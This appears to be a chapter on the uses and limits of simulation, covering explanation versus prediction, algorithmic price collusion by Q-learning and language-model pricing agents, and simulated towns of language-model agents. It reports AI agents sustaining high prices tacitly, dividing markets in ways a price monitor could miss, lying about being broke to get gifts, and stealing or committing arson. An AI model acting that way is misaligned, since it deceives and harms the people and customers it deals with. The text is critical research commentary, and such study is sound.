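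Thompson and Derr consider an explanation flawed if it cannot predict when an event will happen. Troitzsch replies that the problem often lies in missing measurements, not in the theory. To predict when an earthquake will happen, geologists would need to know the temperature, pressure and viscosity of rock several kilometres down. A simulated stock-market crash is easy to predict and explain because the researcher can see what every simulated trader knows and wants. She could never enter this information for every trader in a real market, so even with a perfectly accurate model she could at best predict what kind of behaviour to expect.

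Troitzsch's position is more convincing. Someone who doesn't know how much the agents catch can't predict the month in which the lake will empty, but she can explain equally well why it empties. Good prediction doesn't require a correct explanation either, since Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses very well from a wrong account of the heavens. Troitzsch concludes that the symmetry thesis holds in logic but not in practice.

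A weaker version of Thompson and Derr's demand is still defensible. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas treats explanations as tools for generating new predictions and regards any that generate none as suspect, though she does not require explanation and prediction to match. She values predictions as a check on the imagination. These predictions needn't concern the future. The Anasazi team tuned its simulated households to the record of one valley. Researchers could run the same households on the soil and rainfall of a neighbouring valley to predict what archaeologists should find there.

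People who run AI systems mostly need to predict what will happen if they change something, a kind of prediction the 2009 exchange hardly touched. Penn's Computational Social Science Lab describes a scheme by Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and others that sorts research by whether it aims to explain or to predict, and by whether it involves an intervention. The rarest work combines explanation, prediction and intervention by using causal relationships to predict outcomes that nobody has yet seen. A prediction that agents will stop hoarding if operators hide the queue from them belongs in this category.

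*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that a simulation can reproduce the path of a whole group and still be inadequate for designing interventions. Reproducing that path may be enough for forecasting the same group outcome under conditions close to those already tested.

### Seven purposes and how to judge them

Epstein's list doesn't help much in judging a particular simulation, because he doesn't say what would count as success for each reason. Bruce Edmonds and several other social-simulation researchers used a shorter list of seven purposes and set a standard for each. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) rated how well language-model agents suit each purpose, and the last column below gives those ratings.

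| Purpose | What counts as success | Common mistake | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model reliably anticipates data its makers did not have, accurately enough to be useful. | Counting a good fit to known data | Mixed |
| Explanation | Plausible mechanisms lead step by step to the observed outcome. | Expecting it to predict the next case | Weak |
| Description | The model captures what matters in a particular case, with evidence for each part. | Treating one case as a general explanation | Moderate |
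| Theoretical exploration | Researchers establish how a set of mechanisms behaves across many conditions. | Taking this for an explanation of something real | Mixed |
| Illustration | One example makes an idea clear. | Assuming that the example is typical | Mixed |
| Analogy | The model suggests a fruitful way to think about something else. | Treating the resemblance as evidence | Moderate |
| Social learning | A group comes to understand a shared problem and one another's views. | Trusting the model's numbers because the group helped build it | Strong |

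Modellers often fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest. Edmonds's group doesn't count this as prediction, because the modeller can see the rest too and can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Prediction also requires the modeller to say when the model works and when it doesn't, since otherwise nobody can tell whether to rely on it next time.

Their example of a model used for explanation is a simulation of rice farming in Bali that the anthropologist Stephen Lansing helped build. In Bali, a system of temples coordinates who gets water and when. By trying out alternatives in the simulation, Lansing could show how the system worked and what advantages it had. He did not need to predict that farmers elsewhere would invent water temples, and the model gave him no basis for doing so.

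A descriptive model can be even more local. One simulation reproduced how staff at a British water company dealt with crises at a pumping station, and its designer built it from long discussions with them. The simulation succeeds if it is faithful to that station. Someone who wants to explain why crises in general go wrong would have to find out which of the simulation's many details mattered and look at other stations.

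Theoretical exploration needs no data about the world, but it does need a thorough search of the model's settings. Such a search showed that Zollman's result about scientists who share too much is not general. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) says that exploratory findings from language-model agents should hold when the instructions are paraphrased, and that these agents cannot currently support precise predictions, such as election results.

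Illustrations are easy to confuse with analogies, which are looser. An illustration is exact, so it can refute a general claim, as the fixed-catch lake does. Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player did well. He compared this with the unofficial truces between trenches in the First World War. The comparison changed how people think about cooperation. Edmonds's group counts it as an analogy because Axelrod didn't check the model against any measurements from the trenches.

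The strong rating for social learning reflects how well language models handle conversation and role play. The weak rating for explanation comes from a thought experiment by Zeng and colleagues about the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads using two numbers, one for the influence of advertising and one for that of people who already have the product. If the simulated product spreads too fast, the modeller can lower a number and see what happens. The thought experiment replaces the formula with a hundred language-model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony, who have one conversation a year that has to represent everything that happened that year. If the product now spreads too fast, the modeller has to rewrite personalities, prompts or memories without knowing which is responsible.

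These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern language models that stand in for people. When the target is itself a population of language-model agents, imitating people awkwardly matters much less, but the lack of numbers to adjust is just as serious a problem.

### A new purpose needs a new justification

Edmonds's group says that success at any one of the seven purposes doesn't imply success at another, so anyone who puts a model to a new use has to justify it for that use. This usually means rebuilding much of the model. In the Cévennes, in southern France, farmers took part in role-playing games about pine trees spreading into their pastures, then asked to plan their land management with the computer model behind the games. The researchers had not designed it for that, so they made a new version with a more detailed map.

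*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book written for the Club of Rome, presented a world model in which delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could lead to a dramatic fall in population. The book stated that its graphs were not exact predictions, but it also called the model developed enough to be "of some use to decision-makers", without making clear what use. This encouraged many readers to mistake the graphs for forecasts, and critics attacked them as bad forecasts.

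In a hypothetical simulation, forty language-model agents each order one drug for one hospital from a shared warehouse. Deliveries match what the hospitals use, so there is no real shortage. Every agent can see the warehouse stock, and when it dips, some agents order early to be safe. This lowers the stock further, and more agents order early. In 34 of 100 runs, the warehouse empties within thirty simulated days.

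The model succeeds as an illustration. It refutes the belief that a warehouse cannot run out while deliveries keep up with use, and one clear run would have been enough to do that. The team made good choices for an illustration. It left out late deliveries and the pharmacists who can cancel an order to keep the example clear, and it started the warehouse with six days of stock because with twenty days almost nothing happened and the demonstration was dull.

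If someone then puts the result on a slide as "a 34% chance of running out in the first month", it becomes a forecast, and every choice that was harmless before is now a problem. The 34% is the frequency with six days of stock, which the team chose because it made the warehouse run out often enough to be interesting. If the real warehouse holds fifteen days of stock, the figure is almost no guide to it. To make a forecast, the team would have to put the pharmacists and late deliveries back into the model, and use the exact language model and instructions that the hospitals will use.

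The team now has a candidate forecast, which it still has to test by defining what counts as running out, writing down a probability before each month begins, and waiting for the outcome. One month's result would be very little evidence, because a 34% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Suppose the team forecasts 34% every month for a year, and the months are independent. It should expect the warehouse to run out in about four of them. If the forecasts were right, the chance of at most one such month would be only about 5%, so that result would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high.

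Edmonds (2023), in *The practice and rhetoric of prediction*, recommends that modellers avoid even giving the impression that a model can predict until others have repeatedly and independently verified its predictions. He warns that people who don't build models themselves are the most likely to be misled.

Elsenbroich and Badham (2022), in *Negotiating a Future that is not like the Past*, suggest that modellers offer "justified stories" in the meantime. These are futures that fit both the theory and the available data, whether or not anyone expects them to happen. Their example is JuSt-Social, an agent-based model that planners in North East England used during the Covid pandemic. Users adjusted its settings until simulated hospital admissions resembled the real ones, then ran it forward to estimate future demand. Elsenbroich and Badham decline to call the result a prediction, because many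 causal paths could have produced the same admissions so far, and those paths may diverge later.

That is an honest account of what such a model can support. The limit is harder to respect in a hospital, where a planner must decide how many beds to staff next month and will use the number from whichever story she finds most believable.

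## Pricing algorithms, from simulated collusion to market data

Software now sets prices for many online sellers and petrol stations. In researchers' simulations, pricing software settled on high prices without being programmed to. Researchers later looked for the same failure in a real market, so we can compare the simulations with market data.

The best-known simulation comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

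### Two sellers and a list of prices

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, both simultaneously choose a price from a list of 15, and customers then buy one product, the other or neither. If each seller chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. If they acted as a single monopolist, both would charge about 1.93.

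*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment, reduced the list to these two prices, which makes the conflict easy to see. Each cell gives the first seller's profit for the round.

| | Competitor charges 1.47 | Competitor charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.118 | 0.338 |

When two sellers each choose between a high and a low price, the low price earns more in a single round whatever the competitor does, but both sellers earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. Firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high if each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by such a threat, as do Calvano and colleagues. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses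 the word more loosely, for any prices above the competitive level. Customers pay the same either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for explaining why prices are high.

### How the sellers learn

The sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table with a row for every combination of last round's two prices and a column for every price it could charge now. That makes 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit from now on if the seller charges that price in that situation. After each round, the seller updates only the cell it has just used:

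new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, ·)]

Here s is the situation the seller was in, a is the price it charged and π is the profit it earned. The last term is the highest number in the row for the new situation, s′. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so profit earned one round later counts for 5% less.

Suppose a cell holds 6.0, the seller earns 0.34, and the highest number in the next row is 6.4. The new evidence is 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.42. The cell's value moves 15% of the way towards 6.42, to about 6.06.

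At first the sellers choose prices almost entirely at random, because they have to try a price to learn what it earns. As the rounds pass, they experiment less and increasingly charge whichever price has the highest number in the current row. They can't communicate, they start with no strategy for dealing with a competitor, and nobody instructs them to keep prices high.

### What they learned to charge

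Calvano and colleagues let each pair play until neither seller's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. They then measured the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means the sellers earn what they would under competition, and a gain of 100% means they earn as much as a monopolist. The team tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed at which experimentation fades, and average gains ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination they examined most closely, the gain was 85%, so each seller earned about 44% more than under competition. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

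The result also held under most other changes. Random swings in demand lowered the gain to between 70% and 80%, and letting the sellers choose from 100 prices lowered it to 70%. The gain fell furthest, to below 60%, when a competitor entered and left the market at random. These figures slightly overstate the effect of collusion, because the exact competitive price isn't on the list, and rounding it up to the next listed price produces a gain of about 12% even without collusion.

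Two further checks suggested that the sellers had learned to take future rounds into account. Gains were small when the sellers had no memory of past prices. Gains also fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, which puts most of the weight on the current round.

### One seller has to cut its price

High prices alone could mean that the sellers had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled, forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both follow their tables again.

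The other seller cut its price in the round after the forced cut. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it typically dropped its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Both prices usually returned to their starting levels over the next five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the seller that made it worse off, typically lowering its discounted profit by 3% to 4%.

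After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. The team argued that this pattern makes sense as punishment, and that a system mechanically drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to produce it. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude in the strict economic sense.

### High prices without a threat

This conclusion about punishment is much weaker than the finding of high prices. Den Boer and colleagues show why with the two-price game. Suppose both sellers always charge the high price, except after a round in which seller 1 alone charged the low one. If a researcher forces seller 1 to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. The cut costs seller 1 money, so the pattern looks like punishment. But if seller 2 cuts its price, seller 1 doesn't respond. Seller 2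 could undercut seller 1 in every round and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338.

Forcing seller 2 to cut as well would expose this pair. With 15 prices, however, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can check them all. When den Boer and colleagues ran the two-price game 1,000 times, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of runs ended in an equilibrium that included punishment. Many of the high prices therefore had a cause other than punishment.

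In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) returned to the 15-price market with 1,024 trained pairs of pricing algorithms. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut, then stopped all learning and ran further tests.

First, they forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other seller responded by lowering its own price, much as it did when its rival's price was cut. A rule that punishes price increases is possible in theory, but it would be an odd way to protect high prices.

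They also followed each pair from all 225 combinations of starting prices. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle. These pairs would return to that outcome after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence about the purpose of the response. Calvano and colleagues had found something similar in 92% of their sessions but took it as a sign that cooperation was robust.

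The most telling test was whether a seller could profit by undercutting the other. When one seller's table is frozen, the other faces a fixed problem, so a computer can calculate its most profitable strategy exactly. A single-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the original experiment. But the best possible strategy earned 17.5% more on average than the seller was earning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the sellers' prices as "merely undisturbed". The sellers had stopped experimenting, so they never tried the more profitable strategies. When the researchers retrained five pairs under conditions closer to those of the original experiment, the available improvement fell to 10.4%.

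If no threat keeps prices high, the cause could be how the sellers learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compare two ways of learning from the same round. Suppose a seller charges $7 and its competitor charges $8. A seller that learns only from what it did updates its estimate for $7, while one that also works out what it would have earned at every other price updates all its estimates.

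In the basic market, the product costs 2 to make, the monopoly price is 10, and the sellers optimize only for the current round. Sellers that considered alternative prices quickly reached competitive prices, while those that learned only from their own actions settled far above cost. The latter can get stuck because, as long as the current price has the highest estimate, they never update their low estimates for other prices. Having the sellers experiment more helped only a little, while giving them the information that customers buy less when the price rises helped much more.

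When Asker and colleagues let the sellers value future profits and remember past prices, even those that considered alternative prices charged more than the competitive price, though less than the others did. The threat of retaliation may explain some of this excess, but much of it remained in versions without memory, where retaliation is impossible.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar diagnosis by simulating battery operators. They found that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than from sophisticated algorithms, and that a regulator could restore good outcomes by intervening while the algorithms were learning.

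All these objections concern the mechanism. The basic possibility claim, that independent learners can reach high prices without instructions or communication, still holds, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso strengthened it by reproducing the result in a large new set of runs. The evidence that learned punishment keeps those prices high is much weaker.

### Would a real seller get there?

Calvano and colleagues describe their experiment as a "proof-of-concept demonstration" and list many of its limits. But they also write that algorithmic collusion "might not be that improbable" and that competition authorities should probably take the results as a warning. These statements are partly a forecast, and they face further objections that don't apply to the demonstration.

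The simulated sellers took a long time to settle, between about 400,000 and several million rounds. At the midpoint of the settings, the average was 850,000 rounds, or about eight years if they set prices every five minutes. Prices begin to rise well before the sellers settle, so a firm might see some of the benefit earlier.

Den Boer and colleagues make the same point using discounted profits. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rounds after 165 contribute less than a thousandth of a seller's total discounted profit. During the first 165 rounds, the sellers still choose prices almost entirely at random. They earn more than competitive profits, but only because the prices they can choose from average about 1.70, well above the competitive price of 1.47. If those prices were centred on the competitive price, choosing at random would earn about 22% less than competitive profits.

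Den Boer and colleagues also tried discount factors close to 1, which are arguably more realistic for a firm that changes its prices every few minutes. With the original list of prices, the profit gain stayed above 70%, but with the centred list it fell much further. In the two-price game, equilibria with punishment disappeared.

Firms could also avoid the wait by training their algorithms in a simulation before using them. But each pair of algorithms learns its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, which was still tens of thousands of rounds. It did not recover when learning was switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso scored pairs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, and found that re-pairing lowered the average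 from 0.67 to 0.13.

Firms must also have a reason to choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, a standard algorithm that gradually shifts towards the prices that have earned more. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49 on a version of the profit gain that counts every round from the start. When one seller switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its Q-learning competitor scored 0.26. Either firm would therefore gain by switching. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulated firms start at the same moment with the same algorithm and settings, and suggests that real firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to match so closely.

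Whether pricing algorithms collude depends on their design. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites work in which Q-learners that keep experimenting enough do not collude. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on whether people let such algorithms set prices, cites evidence that some companies use them in practice.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a lower bound on the chance that high prices emerge among firms that set prices with Q-learning. The bound holds only if the firms' software learns and experiments as the theorem assumes.

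### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which made it possible to look for collusion in a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the difference between what a station charges and what its fuel costs.

The researchers first had to work out which stations used the software, because no public record listed them. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of algorithmic pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to competitors. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available, which is some evidence that the method detected real adoption. The method could still misclassify stations, since a station could change its habits for other reasons.

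The next problem was that stations choose whether to adopt the software. If owners tend to buy it when they expect a good year, their margins might rise without the software having any effect. The team therefore used brand headquarters' adoption decisions to predict which stations would adopt. Those decisions are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station, so the adoption they bring about gives a fairer test of the software's effect.

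Adoption raised margins, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were two stations, the result depended on how many of them adopted:

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, with no local competitor | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, both adopt | Increase |

This pattern rules out the most innocent explanation, that the software raised margins just by estimating customer demand better. If it had, stations with no competitors should have benefited too. The effect seems to come from how the stations' prices respond to one another, which makes it a collective failure.

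The stations' software may not have learned what the simulated sellers learned. The researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software, and did not look inside the programs. At ten price changes a day, a station would also need more than 230 years to complete the 850,000 rounds in the simulation. Software trained elsewhere could start faster, but it would then face the re-pairing problem.

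Several other mechanisms could produce the same table, including a mistake in estimating demand. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller loses 73% of its sales if it alone moves from the competitive to the monopoly price, but only 23% if both sellers do. A program that ignores its competitor, and happens to raise prices when the competitor does, will underestimate how sensitive customers are to its price and charge too much. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that firms' prices can start to move together in this way even when the firms experiment independently and there is no punishment. A station without competitors could not make this mistake, so this explanation also fits the lack of any increase at such stations.

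Speed is another possible explanation. Asker and colleagues describe work by Brown and MacKay, who argue that a firm that lets an algorithm set its prices can commit itself to a strategy that leads to higher prices. A competitor has less reason to cut its price if it knows the algorithm will respond automatically. In that case, a programmer might have written the rules that matter, with no learning involved. Stations might also share a software supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the petrol study, discuss the possibility that a software provider acts as a hub for coordination among the firms that adopt its product.

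To tell these apart, investigators would need something like the forced price cut, and preferably a forced price rise too. Ordinary market data rarely contain either, because they record only what the programs did in the situations that arose. With access to the software, a researcher could run both tests in a copy of the local market.

### Sellers that read instructions

Language models can start setting prices straight away, which removes one of the strongest objections to the original forecast. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that the models need no costly training for each market and can work from instructions in ordinary language, which makes their real use plausible.

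Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents in the same kind of market as the Q-learners. Each agent received its instructions, the history of prices and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they could not message each other. Within a few hundred rounds, they were charging well above the competitive price.

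Small differences in the instructions changed how far the agents' prices rose above the competitive price. One version told the agents to pursue long-run profit. Another also reminded them that a seller who undercuts its competitor will usually sell more. Agents with the reminder charged less, but still more than the competitive price. Neither version mentions coordination, and a manager could easily write either one without much thought.

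The researchers also examined the agents' written plans and found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. A seller that avoids cutting its price because it expects retaliation is responding to a threat, which looks closer to the economist's idea of collusion than anything in a Q-learner's table. But written plans are not always a reliable record of why a model acted, so behavioural tests are still needed. One useful test would be to give the agents new partners. Q-learners lose most of their coordination with a new partner, because each pair developed its own way of coordinating. Two copies of one language model might coordinate just as well with new partners, because they have the same training in every market.

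Besides keeping prices high, such agents can avoid competing by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents sold several products and chose how much of each to supply, and different agents concentrated on different products. A monitor that checked only for matching prices might miss this.

These experiments show that collusion is also possible with a new kind of agent, and they make it more plausible that it could arise quickly. They don't show how often it would occur, because that depends on the models and instructions that firms actually use.

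### What the simulation anticipated

The Q-learning experiment showed that ordinary learning programs could keep prices high with no agreement and no instruction to do so. This was a valuable possibility proof because some economists, before the petrol study, thought it would be very hard for algorithms to coordinate without communicating, and a few writers have dismissed the idea as science fiction. The German petrol data then showed margins rising where competing stations had both adopted pricing software. The simulation was right about the direction of the effect and about where to look for it, in markets where several sellers use algorithms.

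The simulation by Calvano and colleagues did not forecast even the direction of price changes. Their paper named no market in which prices would rise, and it appeared in print three years after pricing software had spread through German petrol stations. They gave every seller the same type of algorithm and left competition between different types for later research. Their experiment therefore did not show what would happen when only one of two stations adopted the software, a case that later provided the most informative comparison.

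The simulation also did not show how large the effect would be in a real market. An 85% profit gain means that profit was 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers could calculate both levels because they had written the demand curve themselves, but at a real station both are unknown. A forecast would have needed a size and a time frame, such as "margins will rise by at least a tenth within two years of both stations adopting", and the simulated sellers' tables contain neither.

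## Experiments with societies of language-model agents

The sellers that Calvano and colleagues trained may have had little in common with the software at German petrol stations. Experiments with language models can match deployed systems much more closely, because researchers can put the same models that companies already use in their agents, such as Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT, into a simulated town.

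The agents in such a town can themselves be the subject of study, whereas the artificial households of Long House Valley stood in for people. If we want to know how agents that run on Gemini treat one another, we can watch ten of them in a simulation, which is closer to an experiment than to the kind of modelling that Grüne-Yanoff criticised.

A simulated society of AI agents can mislead even when the agents are real language models, because somebody has to invent the environment, the incentives and the mix of agents. Early research on captive wolves had a similar weakness. In the 1940s the zoologist Rudolph Schenkel described zoo wolves as constantly competing for rank, and the idea of the alpha wolf spread from there. But the zoo had put unrelated adults into one enclosure, and biologists who later followed wild packs found that most are families led by the parents.

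### Five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) places ten agents in an unusually elaborate simulated town, with more than 40 locations, New York's actual weather and live news. Each agent has a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and keeps a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. The agents have more than 120 tools, for actions ranging from hugging a neighbour to proposing a law. A proposal passes if 70% vote for it.

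The team ran five towns for fifteen days each, with the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four towns, a single model ran all ten agents, and the fifth mixed agents run by all four models. To save money, the team used cheaper models instead of each company's best. The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by the developer, Emergence AI.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
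|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, with real dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | A few proposals before the end |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most active, and closely divided |

These totals are uncertain. Emergence AI counts 352 crimes in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237. A language model that classified every logged action flagged 600, partly because it also flagged lies, failed attempts and agents' notes about their earlier crimes.

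The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. Agents told several neighbours that they had no money left and would shut down without a gift, although the town's ledger showed that they still had some. The team confirmed 18 such claims, but these came from only a few episodes, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five. The 98% approval rate is also odd, since every agent had instructions not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues treat any rate above 85% as rubber-stamping.

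The Emergence World researchers ran each town several times but report one representative run for each. They say that the broad outcome stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claim about which model is better. *Guardrails Between Agents*, whose authors have a commercial interest in the safeguard it tests, rebuilt the Grok town and tuned it to resemble the original. Even so, three runs under identical rules ended with from two to seven survivors and from 0 to 33 crimes. As of November 2026, the published results from Emergence World cover only this first season.

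### What killed the agents

Under the town's rules, an agent can die in only two ways, by running out of energy or by losing a vote on its removal. Because an attack cannot kill an agent directly, it is doubtful that the society in the Grok row destroyed itself through violence.

Each agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging takes credits, the town's money. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Theft could therefore kill an agent indirectly, since a thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits. But the Grok and Gemini towns both had between four and five crimes per agent per day, and every Gemini agent survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes in total before they died. According to Emergence AI, they died because they failed to do what they needed to do to survive.

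Both extinctions therefore depended heavily on the energy rule and were not massacres. Agents had to keep recharging, a chore invented for the simulation, and those running on two of the four models failed to do so. This could still matter outside the town, because an agent that fails to recharge might also fail to renew a security certificate.

Akkil and colleagues also invented the incentives for crime. Each agent has to maintain its "influence" as well as its energy. Its instructions list punching and intimidating others as ways to do this, alongside hugging people and writing good blog posts, but also state that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool comes with advice to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontations if necessary. Akkil and colleagues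 explain that they included the criminal tools to create genuine moral dilemmas.

For these reasons, the absolute number of crimes is nearly meaningless as an estimate of anything outside the town. The objection applies less to the differences between towns. The Claude agents read the same prompts inviting violence as the Gemini agents and didn't act on them, so the prompts alone can't explain the 683 crimes in the Gemini town.

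The simulation did little to prevent crime. The program rejected a vote from an agent that wasn't at the town hall, but it carried out a punch whenever the two agents were close enough. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but the only listed effect was to create a complaint. Any punishment had to come from the residents, through a proposal that 70% supported. The experiment therefore shows how these models behave when rules exist mainly as text. Akkil and colleagues sensibly conclude that software should block forbidden actions instead of relying on agents to refrain from them. The theft figures have little bearing on payment systems that already do this.

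### Neighbours from other companies

In the mixed town, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Akkil and colleagues compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules there with the share when all the agents ran on that model.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
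| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this pattern normative drift, in which an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. If so, a company that tests an agent only among copies of that agent will learn too little about how it behaves among other agents.

The 0.04% in the Claude row consists of three actions by one agent, Kade, who on day 10 threatened a Gemini agent called Flora and then stole from her twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library, each of them twice. Kade took more than 4,000 other actions without breaking the rules, and the other Claude agent never broke them. Emergence AI's interpretation is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers in order to compete or survive, but Kade's actions look more like retaliation against Flora than gradual adoption of other agents' norms.

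The drop for Grok is much larger and harder to explain. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere in the paper they praise the Claude agents for doing research despite living among a "high-violation majority". Both descriptions refer to the same ten agents. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, so most residents were fairly peaceful.

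Another, simpler explanation for part of the drop is that Grok played different sets of roles in the two towns. In the mixed town, it played a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist, whereas in its own town it played all ten roles, including the conflict mediator. The team has released the logs, so someone could make a fairer comparison using only the three roles that Grok played in both towns.

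Kade's behaviour is enough to show that a model with no violations in one population can commit some in another. Finding out how often this happens, and whether mixing models usually makes agents behave better or worse, would require many mixed towns with the roles shuffled between models.

### A forecast from the first week

Akkil and colleagues also found that the towns' crime counts had separated within a week, and that each town's final character was "essentially fixed by then". They conclude that early data might let operators predict where a population is heading and intervene in time.

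These five runs provide little evidence that an early-warning system would work, though one would be very useful. In two of the towns, every agent had died by the end of the first week, so the early data for those towns already included the outcome.

Early data would have missed important developments in two of the other three towns. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, then 29 acts of deception over the next eight. In the mixed town, crime rose steeply until day 11 and then levelled off. The more obvious explanation, which Emergence AI mentions, is that seven of the ten residents were dead, though Akkil and colleagues wonder whether the residents had developed some restraint.

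The outcomes are partly a matter of judgement. Under the team's written criteria, a town has collapsed if fewer than half of its agents are still operating at some point before the fifteen days are over. The mixed town kept three of its ten agents, but the team classified it under "complexity". The team described the GPT-5-mini town as dysfunctional, a category meant for towns whose population is intact. If the criteria are applied strictly, three of the five towns collapsed. Anyone who wants to forecast collapse has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases.

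Because each town has only one published run, anyone who knew which model ran a town could "predict" its fate without looking at the first week. A real test of whether early data predicts failure would use a configuration in which some runs fail and others don't. It would run that configuration perhaps fifty times, record on day three of each run the probability that it will fail, and check whether the runs with high probabilities fail more often.

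Emergence AI draws almost the opposite lesson about monitoring from the same experiment. In its post, it describes sudden tipping points and warns that operators who monitor and intervene may be too slow. Either view could be right for some populations, but five towns are too little evidence to choose between them.

### The fishery with less scenery

GovSim, the fishery simulation by Piatti and colleagues, has a much sparser setting, and its five agents do little besides harvest and talk to one another. The team tested fifteen models in each of three scenarios: the fishery, a shared pasture, and factories that pollute a river. The shared resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations.

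These agents could not hit each other or steal credits. They mostly failed to keep their total harvest low enough, so the mechanism of failure is much easier to see than in the town. Communication was essential to the groups that succeeded. When the team added a greedy newcomer to a cooperating group, inequality rose and cooperation sometimes broke down.

Piatti and colleagues then tested a remedy from moral philosophy called universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone acted as you are about to. Before each harvest, the agents read an extra sentence. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), it warned them that the stock would shrink by the following month if everyone harvested more than f(t), the largest sustainable harvest per agent at that moment. Groups given this sentence sustained the resource significantly better.

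The result suggests that many of the agents had not worked out the consequences of their own harvests. But the sentence that prompts agents to think about what everyone does also contains the answer. When the lake is full, that answer would be the number ten, which an agent could copy without any moral reasoning.

Two more prompts would help to separate these explanations. One would ask each agent to imagine everyone making the same choice, without stating the sustainable catch. The other would state that the sustainable catch is ten tons, without mentioning everyone else's choices. If only the second worked, the agents would need help with arithmetic, and a deployed agent would need a reliable estimate of f(t), which is not given in a real fishery.

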